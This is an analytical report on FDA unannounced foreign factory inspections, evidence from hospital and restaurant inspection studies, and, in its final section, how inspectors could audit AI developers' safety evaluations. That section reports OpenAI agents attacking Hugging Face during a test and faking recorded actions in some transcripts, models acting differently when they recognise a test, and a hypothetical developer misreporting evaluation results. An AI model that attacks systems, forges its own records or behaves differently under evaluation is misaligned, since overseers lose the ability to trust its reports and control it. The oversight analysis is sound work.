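The final classification is also a doubtful measure because the FDA may downgrade an inspector's recommendation when a factory promptly fixes a problem or promises to. In fiscal 2018–2020, it downgraded 137 of the 336 foreign surveillance and for-cause inspections for which inspectors had recommended OAI. A surprise visit could therefore uncover a serious fault and still end as "voluntary action indicated" because the owner repaired the fault the following week.

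### Progress, staff and wasted trips

By May 2024, a little over two years in, the FDA had started 142 of the planned 500 or so inspections, according to GAO.

| Country | Unannounced | Preannounced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 94 | 20 | 114 |
| China | 16 | 12 | 28 |
| Both | 110 | 32 | 142 |

The arms were far from balanced. At an OAI rate of 10 percent, the 20 announced inspections in India would produce about two serious findings, too few for a useful comparison. The FDA can add announced inspections later, but the two arms would then cover partly different years, and enforcement priorities or the factories may have changed in between.

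In slides from October 2025, Sweeney described the pilot as about 61 percent complete. If that figure refers to inspections, the FDA had done about 305, and its pace had risen from between five and six a month to nearly ten. At that pace, it would reach 500 around mid-2027. Sweeney named staffing, logistics and cost as the main challenges and listed the evaluation as still in progress.

Sending inspectors in pairs is hard for an agency that is short of them. Members of the FDA's foreign drug cadre, a US-based group that does only foreign inspections, each complete 16 to 18 a year. Providing a second inspector for 250 visits would take one cadre member about 15 years, or all 18 people who were in the cadre in June 2024 most of a year.

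| Group | Vacant posts, November 2021 | Vacant posts, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General pool in the United States | 20 of about 230 | 37 of about 230 |
| Foreign drug cadre | 10 of 20 | 3 of 21 |
| India office | 1 of 6 | 4 of 7 |
| China office | 4 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

The FDA filled most of the positions in the cadre, partly with money for the pilot, while the offices in India and China lost staff. Staff in these offices are the best placed to make surprise visits because they already live in the country, whereas inspectors based in the United States may need several months to get visas and arrange travel. The FDA's 2021 plan for the pilot relied on the two offices for this reason, but the agency later expected the cadre to do most of the work.

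Between October 2021 and June 2024, the FDA hired 105 inspectors into the general pool and lost the same number. Many of those who remain are inexperienced, and a new recruit typically needs two or three years before inspecting alone abroad. The FDA identified travel, pay, training, workload and work-life balance as the main reasons people leave. It had plans to improve pay and training, but no full plan for travel, workload or work-life balance, because reducing travel or workload could mean fewer inspections. A programme that sends two people where one used to go increases the amount of travel.

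The pilot has been harder to run in China than in India. FDA officials told GAO that travel restrictions, a new visa process and new laws on espionage and national security slowed it there. The House Energy and Commerce Committee warned that China's broad reading of its security law could let officials arrest inspectors or withhold records. Concern about arbitrary enforcement of such laws has also made posts in FDA's China office difficult to fill.

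Wasted trips have been a smaller problem. In the first phase in India, the FDA failed to complete two unannounced inspections as planned. One factory had gone out of business. The other was under an import alert, which lets the FDA stop its products at the border, and staff there said they were not ready. Such a factory may lose little by delaying an inspection, since the FDA can already keep its products out. In both cases, the inspectors began a surprise inspection at another factory the next day. Twice, inspectors arrived to find another country's regulator already at work, which caused no difficulty. The FDA concluded that it did not need to redesign the pilot.

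The agency planned a separate pilot in mainland China that would use independent interpreters from the State Department at 34 to 119 inspections. In May 2024, the agency did not expect the pilot to start before fiscal 2025 because it was giving priority to the unannounced inspections.

### Expansion before the final evaluation

On 6 May 2025, the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections to foreign factories that make food, medicines and other medical products. *FDA to expand unannounced foreign inspections after Trump executive order* (Eglovitch and Mezher, 2025) reported that the decision followed an executive order by President Trump. The pilot was still far from complete, and the only evaluation GAO had described covered its first phase in India.

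The FDA based its case for expanding on fairness as well as the pilot. Martin Makary, then the commissioner, called advance notice for foreign companies "a double standard", because American factories usually get none. That argument doesn't depend on how many more violations surprise visits find. The number matters more for staffing, because an agency that can't fill its posts has to choose between one surprise visit by two inspectors and two announced visits by one inspector each.

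The share of inspections that are unannounced has since risen steeply. *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise* (Miller and Zeta, August 2026) gives figures for the FDA's two foreign offices. The counts below are approximate, calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Office | Period | All inspections | Unannounced | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Fiscal 2025 | 139 | 65 (47%) | 74 |
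| India | Part of fiscal 2026 | 76 | 66 (87%) | 10 |
| China | Fiscal 2025 | 192 | 36 (19%) | 156 |
| China | Part of fiscal 2026 | 114 | 70 (61%) | 44 |

The India office made about as many surprise visits in part of fiscal 2026 as in all of fiscal 2025. Surprise visits rose as a share of its inspections mostly because it made almost no announced ones. The China office nearly doubled its surprise visits and also made far fewer announced ones. Both offices may end the year with fewer inspections overall, but this is uncertain because Miller and Zeta do not give a cut-off date for the 2026 data.

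These percentages may not describe all FDA inspections in the two countries, because inspectors also fly in from the United States. Miller and Zeta also don't define "unannounced". GAO had earlier reported that staff in these offices gave zero to five days' notice, so a share of only 19 percent in China suggests either a strict definition or a change in practice.

News India Times' *US Regulator Steps Up Surprise Inspections At Indian Drugmakers* repeats the Indian percentages but assigns the 87 percent to a fiscal year that ended on 31 March. The FDA's fiscal year ends in September, so the part-year description in Miller and Zeta is more reliable. In the same article, FDA official Neil Bonzagni said that the agency previously had to coordinate inspections through its local counterparts or public health authorities. Ending that practice removes another way for a factory to learn of a visit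 in advance.

The expansion makes the rest of the pilot harder to run. Once most visits are unannounced, a factory in India has reason to stay ready all year, even if it later receives eight weeks' notice. The pilot's two arms might then produce similar results because surprise visits had improved behaviour everywhere. The FDA could also find it awkward to keep announcing inspections for an experiment after calling notice a double standard. As of October 2026, the FDA does not appear to have published a final evaluation of the pilot.

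Recent results from Indian factories don't fill the gap in the evidence. Rediff's *Indian pharma companies see sharp drop in adverse USFDA findings in 2025* (2026) reported that 20 of 284 drug inspections in 2024 (7 percent) and 11 of 212 in 2025 (5 percent) were classified OAI. Serious findings became slightly rarer while surprise visits were probably becoming more common. But the share of inspections with any objectionable conditions rose from 44 to 49 percent. An analyst quoted by Rediff thought the weaker factories had already dropped out.

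India Ratings, a credit-rating agency, puts the OAI rate at Indian factories at about 23 percent in 2014, 11 percent in 2024 and 17 percent now, according to Financial Express' *US FDA scrutiny threatens growth prospects of Indian drugmakers*. Its 2024 figure is well above Rediff's, so the two must be counting different things. India Ratings' figures could be cited as evidence that surprise visits find more violations, and Rediff's as evidence against it, but neither source separates announced inspections from unannounced ones.

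### Foreign and domestic deficiency rates

In *FDA Announces Expanded Use of Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities*, the agency claimed that it had found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as in the United States, even though foreign firms received advance warning. It gave no numbers, years or definition of "serious", and the announcement covered food and other medical products as well as drugs.

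GAO's figures for drug factories show almost no difference.

| Measure | Foreign | Domestic |
|---|---|---|
| OAI, fiscal 2012–2018 | About 8% | About 7% |
| OAI, fiscal 2018–2020 | 244 of 2,286 (10.7%) | 203 of 1,812 (11.2%) |
| Any deficiency, fiscal 2018–2020 | 1,502 of 2,286 (66%) | 1,167 of 1,812 (64%) |

The FDA's claim could still be true of a different period or of other products, such as food. It could also be closer to the truth for India and China than for foreign factories in general, because GAO found serious deficiencies more common in those two countries than in the United States or the other countries the FDA inspected most often. But for drug factories as a whole, a ratio of more than two is hard to reconcile with GAO's counts, which are the better evidence because anyone can check the arithmetic.

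A more recent study by George Kwiecinski and Kevin Yuan found objectionable conditions in 61.9 percent of foreign inspections and 49.3 percent of American ones from 2014 to 2024, according to its press release, EIN Presswire's *FDA Foreign Inspection Gap Grows as U.S. Drug Imports Surge*. The ratio is about 1.3, and the figures include minor problems. The study draws on 177,170 inspection outcomes. At about 1,700 drug inspections a year, the FDA would have made fewer than 20,000 over that period, so the data presumably include other kinds of product or count some inspections more than once. Kwiecinski has a financial interest in the subject because he runs a company that sells regulatory intelligence.

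The press release infers that surprise visits would probably reveal even more violations abroad, since foreign factories did worse despite weeks of notice. That is plausible, but the figures don't establish it. The rate of findings depends on how many factories have violations and on how often inspectors detect them (the detection rate, q). Different combinations can produce the same result:

| Invented case | Factories with a serious violation | Detection rate | Rate of findings |
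|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14% | 0.8 | 11% |
| Abroad, if notice hides many violations | 22% | 0.5 | 11% |
| Abroad, if notice hides none | 14% | 0.8 | 11% |

The nearly equal rates GAO reported fit the second row as well as the third. Even if q is lower abroad, advance notice may not be the cause. Inspectors there have often worked alone, with a fixed return flight and an interpreter supplied by the factory. The FDA also makes more preapproval inspections abroad than at home, and it chooses factories for routine inspection by risk, so the visits differ.

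The FDA briefly removed the difference in notice during the pandemic by announcing its domestic inspections too, starting in July 2020. It is hard to tell from this change whether notice conceals serious problems at American factories, because the agency also cut its domestic inspections from 694 in fiscal 2019 to 306 in fiscal 2021 and gave priority to urgent cases. That made serious findings more likely and could have masked any fall caused by notice.

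## Studies of announced and unannounced inspections in other fields

The FDA's records do not show how much more inspectors find when they arrive unannounced, mainly because the agency has tended to make unannounced visits to factories it already distrusted. Studies of hospitals and kitchens offer better comparisons, because in some of them notice was given at random, and in others researchers compared the same establishment with and without notice.

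### Hospitals and nursing homes

The most rigorous test took place in Denmark, where public hospitals had to be accredited by outside assessors, who checked them against national standards. *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a trial in 23 of the country's 30 public hospitals, with 12 randomly assigned to unannounced inspections and 11 to announced ones. Every hospital received a date for a meeting with the assessors and assumed that the inspection would take place in the two days before it. The assessors kept to that schedule at the 11 hospitals in the announced group but arrived about three months early at the other 12.

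A doctor and a nurse spent two days at each hospital and rated its departments on 113 indicators. At the hospitals they surprised, 4.0 percent of the ratings fell short of full compliance, against 3.5 percent at the others. The estimated difference was 0.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.3 points fewer shortcomings to 2.5 points more. Ehlers and colleagues concluded that unannounced visits were no more effective. (Their abstract words the result as if surprise had revealed slightly less non-compliance, but their tables show slightly more.)

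The trial was designed to detect a doubling of non-compliance, from 5 to 10 percent, and the result makes a difference that large unlikely. But the reported standard error, 0.98 percentage points, implies that the trial had at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 2.7 points or more, which would mean a rise from 3.5 to 6.2 percent. The trial could easily have missed a rise in non-compliance by a quarter or even a half.

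The study's precision may have been lower still. Ratings from the same hospital tend to be similar, so 16,202 ratings from 23 hospitals carry far less information than 16,202 independent ones. Ehlers and colleagues had assumed a correlation of 0.01 between ratings within a hospital, but found 0.11. By the usual formula, the ratings were equivalent to about 200 independent ones rather than the planned 2,000. The published confidence interval is narrower than this suggests, and may be too narrow.

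The hospitals also risked little from a poor result, because their results were not made public and could not affect their accreditation. Danish doctors were already complaining that preparing for inspections took time away from patients, so some managers may have ignored the announced date. Ehlers and colleagues had heard rumours of this but could not confirm them. If the rumours were true, the trial compared two groups of unprepared hospitals.

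The assessors reported no trouble finding the data, staff or time they needed on the surprise visits. This result is relevant to the FDA's reasons for giving notice, though assessors may have more trouble at small clinics.

*Unannounced, compared with announced inspections* (Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben, 2013) also found that unannounced inspections of Dutch nursing homes revealed no more risks than announced ones, and no different ones. Klerks and colleagues first searched the scientific literature and found only three relevant articles. They then had the homes inspected without notice and again later with notice. The unannounced visits gave a better picture of the care residents received, but Klerks and colleagues thought announced visits were better for assessing how a home was organised.

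The order of the visits makes the comparison hard to interpret. A home could fix problems after the surprise visit, leaving fewer to find at the announced one. But inspectors who already knew the home could find more the second time. The sizes of these opposing biases are unknown.

In Australia, 20 healthcare organisations and seven general practices volunteered for inspections at two days' notice. *An empirical test of short notice surveys in two accreditation programmes* (Greenfield, Moldovan and colleagues) compared the ratings with those from each organisation's last announced inspection. The two sets of ratings were broadly similar, but more organisations would have failed at short notice, and the assessors were harsher on clinical matters than on administrative ones. Like the Dutch result, this suggests that reducing notice reveals more about daily care than about paperwork. But the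 assessors had special training and used a shortened list of priority standards, so the lower ratings may have had other causes.

Australia made short-notice assessment compulsory for all its hospitals after a trial in 2017. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety* describes the plan for a study of how this has affected the hospitals' safety culture.

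### Patient deaths during inspection weeks

An inspection can also change how people work while it is under way. The Joint Commission, an American accreditation body, has inspected hospitals without notice since 2006. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted during an inspection week with those admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before and after. The data covered 1.7 million patients in Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, at 1,984 hospitals.

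Healthcare Dive reported that 7.03 percent of patients admitted in inspection weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 percent of those admitted in other weeks, or about one death fewer per 550 admissions. At major teaching hospitals, mortality was 5.93 percent in inspection weeks and 6.41 percent in other weeks. After adjustment, the difference at these hospitals was 0.38 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.74, so the true effect there could be tiny.

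Patients do not know when inspectors will come, so those admitted in inspection weeks should be similar to those admitted in other weeks. The number of admissions did not change significantly, which makes it less likely that hospitals were turning patients away. More careful staff are a plausible explanation, but Barnett and colleagues found no significant change in the secondary outcomes that could have shown what staff did differently.

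All these visits were unannounced, so the study does not measure the effect of notice. But if staff are more careful while inspectors are present, even an unannounced visit will not show how they normally work. Comparisons of announced and unannounced visits would then understate how much behaviour during inspections differs from normal.

### Restaurants and food plants

Restaurant inspections provide larger samples, and the restaurants have more to lose. In Las Vegas, each restaurant must display the grade from its latest inspection at the entrance, and a restaurant that receives more than 40 penalty points ("demerits") must close. Inspectors arrive without notice, but in a casino or shopping mall they often inspect several restaurants in one visit, so all but the first have time to hear that an inspector is in the building.

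*Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (Makofske, 2020) compares inspections of the same restaurant when it was the first one inspected during a visit and when it was inspected later. The main sample has 8,375 inspections of 1,312 restaurants. The later inspections began, on average, about 84 minutes after the inspector arrived. When a restaurant was first, inspectors gave it 21 percent more demerits and cited 31 percent more critical violations, the category most directly linked to illness.

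Makofske tested whether the result could be explained by inspectors starting with the restaurants they expected to be worst, or growing tired by the later ones. The result hardly changed when he controlled for the restaurant's previous score, or when he dropped later inspections that began more than an hour into the inspector's shift.

An earlier study of Los Angeles County, *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance* (Makofske 2018), found a smaller effect. It compared days when an establishment was the only one inspected in its building with days when it was one of several. Across 9,545 inspections, inspectors found 16 percent more major critical violations when only one establishment was inspected. On the other days, the data did not record which establishment was inspected first, so the group treated as warned included some that had no warning. The true effect is therefore probably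 larger.

In 2010 the health department of the Salt Lake Valley in Utah randomly assigned 63 restaurants to announced inspections and 59 to unannounced ones, and inspected each four times. *Examination of the Association Between Announced Restaurant Inspections and Inspection Scores* (2011), a conference abstract from the National Environmental Health Association, gives results for five common violations. Notice significantly reduced the odds of two, poor personal hygiene and dirty equipment. It had no significant effect on food temperatures, cross-contamination or sanitiser strength. With only 122 restaurants, the trial could have missed modest effects on these three.

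A restaurant may have fewer violations at an announced inspection because its kitchen has improved rather than because it is hiding something. *Beneficial Effects of Implementing an Announced Restaurant Inspection Program* (Reske, Jenkins and colleagues, 2007) describes how Minneapolis began giving its roughly 1,000 high-risk restaurants one announced inspection a year in 2002, followed by an unannounced one. The announced visit starts with a long interview with the person in charge and is meant to teach managers to control hazards themselves, so later inspections can go better. The Salt Lake trial's results could reflect such learning, a quick clean before each visit, or both.

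The largest differences come from Finland, but the evidence there is weaker. Kosola, Kiviniemi and Lundén (2022), in *Factors affecting effectiveness of food control inspections in food production establishments*, compared 2,929 announced and 828 unannounced routine inspections of meat, fish and dairy plants that had done well at their previous inspection. Serious faults were 2.4 times as common in the unannounced inspections. However, notice was not assigned at random, and inspectors may have chosen unannounced visits for the plants they trusted least.

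### Which violations notice can hide

If advance notice affects inspection results by giving people time to correct or hide faults, surprise should matter most for faults they can correct quickly and least for broken equipment and tests missed months earlier.

Makofske's Las Vegas results fit this prediction. Restaurants that did not expect an inspection had 26 percent more violations of staff procedures, such as handwashing, which a manager can correct with a reminder. They had only 5 percent more violations that take longer than an afternoon to fix, such as bad plumbing or pests. But the confidence interval for this second figure runs from about 16 percent fewer to 26 percent more, so the contrast is less certain than it appears from the two averages.

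The Salt Lake results only partly fit this explanation. Hygiene and clean equipment are easy to improve before a visit, but so is sanitiser strength, and notice made no significant difference to it.

For a more detailed check, the table gives the share of Finnish inspections in which each item received one of the two worst grades.

| Item inspected | Unannounced | Announced | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
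| Display of the last inspection report | 1.1% | 0.1% | 11.7 |
| Hygiene of food storage | 5.0% | 0.6% | 9.2 |
| Cleanliness and order of premises | 3.6% | 0.8% | 4.5 |
| Maintenance of premises | 4.8% | 1.6% | 3.1 |
| The plant's own sampling and tests | 5.3% | 2.4% | 2.2 |

The order of the ratios is roughly what one would expect. The highest is for pinning up a report, which anyone can do in a minute, although this ratio rests on about five failures in all. The lowest of the 15 items Kosola and colleagues list is for bacteria tests, and a plant that has skipped those cannot go back and take last month's samples.

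However, inspectors also found three times as many serious maintenance faults on surprise visits, and a plant can't easily repair worn floors and walls after a phone call. The plants inspected without notice were therefore probably worse to begin with. If that alone tripled the rate of faults, notice would still explain about another threefold difference in storage hygiene, but little or none of the difference in the plants' own tests.

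### Why the studies disagree

The Danish trial and the Las Vegas study disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The Danish estimate of 0.6 points is about 17 percent of the announced hospitals' rate, close to the 21 percent increase in demerits in Las Vegas. Makofske had thousands of inspections to distinguish such an effect from chance, while Ehlers and colleagues had 23 hospitals. The Danish result is compatible both with no effect and with one as large as that in Las Vegas.

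The stakes may explain some of the remaining difference. A restaurant manager who hears that an inspector is next door can protect her posted grade by cleaning for an hour, whereas a Danish hospital manager in the trial gained nothing from a better rating.

The length of notice also matters, and its effect depends on the task. Kosola and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Nwako in which a day's notice improved the results of food inspections but an hour's notice did not. In Las Vegas, 84 minutes was enough to make a difference on average. Kitchens may therefore get most of the benefit of notice within the first day. A factory that needs a new pump, or a clinic that wants to rewrite 30 files, could gain much more from weeks of notice than from a day's, but none of these studies tested that.

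People may also prepare for a visit that nobody has formally announced. According to *Publication of inspection frameworks*, the Dutch health inspectorate generally arrives unannounced but announces the theme it will inspect in the coming months, such as hygiene in operating theatres. American hospitals know that the Joint Commission returns every 18 to 36 months. In the Danish trial, even the hospitals inspected without notice were expecting assessors three months later and may have started preparing. The difference between hospitals with and without notice shrinks when both groups are partly prepared.

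The pollution studies that Makofske cites examine how the probability of inspection affects compliance. At Norwegian factories and American steelworks, for example, compliance was better where inspections were more likely. This supports the general idea of deterrence but doesn't show how advance notice affects compliance. Makofske also mentions a 2016 study of offshore oil and gas platforms by Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen, in which larger inspection teams imposed more sanctions and more severe ones. That finding strengthens the concern about unequal team sizes in the FDA's pilot in India and China.

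### Applying the results to clinical trial sites

Most of what inspectors find in a kitchen by arriving unannounced has no counterpart at a trial site, where the evidence is mostly old records. A site that missed a blood test last year cannot go back and do it once the FDA gives notice, just as the Finnish plants could not go back and take the previous month's samples. A few days' notice therefore probably makes little difference to whether inspectors find ordinary carelessness.

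However, advance notice can help a site conceal falsified data by giving it time to make its records agree. None of the studies measured this effect, and an average over all violations could hide it. Suppose the FDA inspects 1,000 sites, of which 100 have careless errors that inspectors find with or without notice. Another ten have falsified data, and inspectors would catch six of them without notice but only two with it. Notice would then reduce the total number of sites caught only from 106 to 102.

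| | Without notice | With notice |
|---|---|---|
| Sites with careless errors found | 100 | 100 |
| Sites with falsification found | 6 | 2 |
| All sites with findings | 106 | 102 |

Advance notice has reduced detection of falsification by two thirds but total findings by less than 4 percent. A trial like the Danish one would almost certainly show no difference.

The FDA could run a randomised trial on its own routine site inspections by giving half the sites no notice. In 2023, 10.4 percent of these inspections ended with a Form 483. Five years of inspections at the 2017–2023 pace would give the agency an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in that share to about 14.5 percent. The trial could therefore test for a broad effect on compliance, but it would be far too small to detect the change in the example.

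A more direct test would use the audit trails of sites that keep electronic records. After an announced inspection, the FDA could count the changes staff made to old entries between the phone call and the visit, and compare them with the number in an ordinary week. Inspectors would have to read the changes, since many would be honest corrections. But they would see directly how the site used the notice, instead of inferring it from the number of violations left to find.

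## Inspecting how AI developers run their safety evaluations

AI developers keep most of their test records electronically, so an inspector could check them in a similar way. Before releasing a model, a developer runs safety evaluations, which test what the model can do and how it tends to behave. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), testers typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some tests measure dangerous skills, such as hacking, and others look for problematic behaviour, such as lying.

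Safety evaluation results help an AI developer decide whether to release a model and which safeguards it needs. Like a drug sponsor, the developer mostly tests its own product and publishes a summary, while the records stay inside the company. An inspection of evaluation conduct (how a developer plans, runs, records and reports its tests) would compare the summary with the records.

### What an inspector would check

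In a hypothetical example, a developer tests a new model on 50 hacking tasks. Its policy calls for stronger safeguards if the model solves 20 percent of them. The developer reports publicly that the model solved six, or 12 percent.

| Item | Published report | Developer's records |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The released model | A version saved three weeks before release |
| Attempts | Five per task | Five for 20 tasks, one for the other 30 |
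| Dropped runs | None | Four successful runs discarded after "server errors"; the reruns failed |
| Safeguards | Switched off | Left on; the model refused eight tasks |
| Transcripts of the counted runs | Six tasks solved | Eight tasks solved; the automatic scorer missed two |

Counting the two missed successes and the four discarded ones, the model solved 12 of the 50 tasks, or 24 percent, which is over the threshold. It refused eight tasks and had only one attempt at most of the others, so it might have solved more under other conditions.

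As with participant 014, none of this proves fraud, because servers do fail and a tester can forget to switch off a filter. The inspector would therefore check whether the developer also discarded failed runs that ended in server errors. If it discarded only the successful ones, an accident is no longer a good explanation.

Each of these records has a rough counterpart at a trial site.

| Evaluation record | Trial-site counterpart |
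|---|---|
| Identifier of the model version | Batch number of the trial drug |
| Test plan dated before the first run | Protocol |
| Prompts, tools and attempts used to draw out a capability | Dose prescribed and tablets taken |
| Log of all runs, including dropped ones | List of everyone screened, enrolled and withdrawn |
| Safeguard settings | Rules on which other medicines patients may take |
| Transcripts | Patients' charts |
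| Published report | Data submitted to the FDA |

The comparison is weakest for the effort that testers put into drawing out a capability, which the field calls elicitation. A drug sponsor usually wants its trial to find an effect. If patients skip their tablets, the drug looks weaker and the sponsor loses. A developer that tests for dangerous capabilities usually hopes for a low score, so half-hearted testing works in its favour. (Adverse events are a closer match, because a sponsor also benefits when nobody looks hard for them.)

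There is also no prescribed amount of elicitation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and expected that more elicitation could produce higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. An inspector can count the hours, attempts and tools that testers used, but she can't tell how much more the model could have done. She could compare the testers' effort with the effort the developer puts into getting good scores on the tests it advertises.

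Another difficulty is that a developer can go on training a model after testing it, whereas a batch of tablets stays the same after the trial. OpenAI reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that outside testers of o3 had received both early checkpoints (versions saved during training) and the final launch candidates. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a case from November 2026 in which METR had tested an early version of the model behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. That version was better at AI research than the released one, so in this respect the mismatch made the test more cautious. An inspector could confirm which version the testers used if the developer had recorded a hash, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if the files do.

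Developers can also offer customers the same underlying model with different safeguards. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 differ only in their safeguards, which are more permissive in Mythos, mainly for biology and cybersecurity. A test result therefore applies to a model with particular settings, and the inspector needs both the model and those settings.

A sponsor has to show its protocol to the FDA and an ethics board before a trial of an unapproved drug in the United States, so a later change is easy to spot. A developer that keeps its test plan to itself can rewrite it unnoticed after seeing the results, unless it has deposited a dated copy elsewhere. But a fixed plan doesn't suit every test. OpenAI describes the work it arranges with independent laboratories as open-ended testing, in which the laboratories apply their own methods. Testers who notice something strange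 should pursue it. The inspector would want to know which results came from planned tests and which from exploration, but need not treat every departure from the plan as a violation.

A deleted evaluation run is harder to trace than a patient missing from trial records. The patient remembers the visit and may have a copy of the consent form, whereas a deleted run has no participant to interview. The run still used computer chips, so the compute logs covered in the next section might show it.

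An AI model may be able to alter the transcripts of its own test, which are step-by-step records of what it wrote and did. Patients' charts don't have this weakness. During a hacking test in July 2026, OpenAI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents had faked some of their recorded actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts. All the cases they found were small experiments and easy to spot, but they could not rule out better forgeries.

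An inspector of AI evaluations can repeat an evaluation if the developer has kept the model version and the test. This is a large advantage over clinical trial inspectors, who can't treat participant 014 again. In the invented example, a rerun in which the model solved 12 tasks would cast doubt on the published result of six, even if the records were tidy. Results vary by chance, so the inspector would need several reruns. The model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier joint work with OpenAI that showed how models' awareness of being evaluated affects their behaviour.

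An AI developer can keep complete and accurate records of a poor safety test. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it was very hard to learn much from test results about settings other than the specific ones tried. At the FDA, inspectors check whether the data are genuine, and reviewers judge whether the trial was good enough to rely on. Inspections of AI evaluations would need a similar second step to judge the quality of the test.

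### Who can demand access

The European Union has the clearest legal power to examine advanced AI models. Its AI Act covers "general-purpose" models, which can do many kinds of tasks, and places extra duties on developers whose models pose systemic risks.

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may ask a developer for the documentation that the Act requires and for any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission's AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, according to SpringLex's copy of the article, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024). This power resembles the FDA's remote assessments and has the same weakness, because the developer chooses which files to send. The Commission can fine a developer that fails to respond or supplies incomplete or misleading information, as Lawfare's *How Much Power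 Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Article 101 caps the fine at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Article 92*, in the official text as of July 2026, goes further and lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. The office may do so when the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Its request for access must state the purpose, the reasons and how long the developer has to comply.

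The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, sets out the rules for this access. It can include source code, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and it can match or exceed the access the developer's own employees have. The developer must provide it without undue delay and within the Commission's time limit, which the Commission may extend for good reason.

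Neither text gives the Commission a right to arrive unannounced. The developer always learns that an evaluation is coming and why. But the Commission may require the developer to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do with the model. The developer then knows when the test takes place but can't see the questions the evaluators ask.

US federal officials have no comparable routine power over AI developers. On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page document. Their pledges included working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord did not specify how the reviews should be conducted, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

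| Source of access | What it opens | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| FDA's section 704, for comparison | Trial records, electronic systems and premises | None required before arrival |
| EU AI Act, Article 91 | Documentation and other information | Written request, perhaps after a dialogue |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The model, possibly with its code, weights and hosting infrastructure | Request with reasons and a time limit |
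| White House accord | Whatever the company and its evaluator agree | Silent |

Several states have laws or bills on advanced AI or its auditors, including New York's RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 and California's SB 813 and AB 1405. A federal law could end any access they provide. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress that would override significant parts of state law.

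In November 2026, California's attorney general also sued OpenAI and described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records, but it is slow and usually comes after the harm.

### Inspecting every developer and sampling its evaluations

The FDA inspects about one in a hundred clinical trial sites. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, so an inspectorate could visit all of them every year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an exercise close to this, designed to be repeated periodically. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR assessed companies rather than single models.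 Participation was voluntary, however, and each company approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose.

Full coverage of companies still leaves the inspector with far more tests than she can check. Suppose a developer ran 40 evaluations of a model and misreported two. If she picks four at random and always spots a misreported evaluation when she checks it, the chance that she misses both is

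38/40 × 37/39 × 36/38 × 35/37 = 0.81

So she has a 19 percent chance of finding at least one, by the same formula as for bad trial sites.

| Evaluations checked, out of 40 | Chance of finding at least one of two misreported |
|---|---|
| 4 | 19% |
| 10 | 44% |
| 20 | 76% |
| 31 | 95% |

If the inspector recognizes only half of the misreported evaluations she checks, her chance of catching at least one in a single inspection falls from 19 percent to about 10 percent. Repeated inspections improve her chances. If the developer runs 40 new evaluations every quarter and misreports two of them, an inspector who recognizes every misreported evaluation she checks has a 57 percent chance of catching at least one in a year of quarterly inspections.

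Deterrence also depends on the probability that the inspector checks a given evaluation, which is only 0.1 even though she is certain to visit the company. If she detects half of the misreported evaluations she checks, the loss from being caught has to exceed 20 times the gain from misreporting one. That is much lower than the 200 times in the trial-site example, and a large developer might plausibly face such a loss. But the gain could be enormous if an accurate report would have delayed a release.

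She could improve her odds by looking first at results that matter most and fell just short of a threshold. If eight of the 40 evaluations meet both criteria and the two misreported ones are among them, four random picks from the eight have a 79 percent chance of including at least one. If neither is among them, the chance is zero, so she should also pick some from the other 32.

All this assumes that the list of evaluations, which the developer compiles, is complete. If the developer ran a 41st test, disliked the result and left the test off the list, she won't find it by sampling the other 40. To catch such omissions, she can compare the list with a record made for another purpose. Wijk and colleagues did this for their transcripts. The agents had communicated through a message board, so they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written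 each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board.

Even a single evaluation can produce more text than anyone can read. Many of the transcripts from the attack on Hugging Face ran to millions of tokens (a token is about three quarters of an English word). At 250 words a minute, a million tokens would take 50 hours to read. If each of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were only a million tokens long, one person would need more than 30 working years to read them all.

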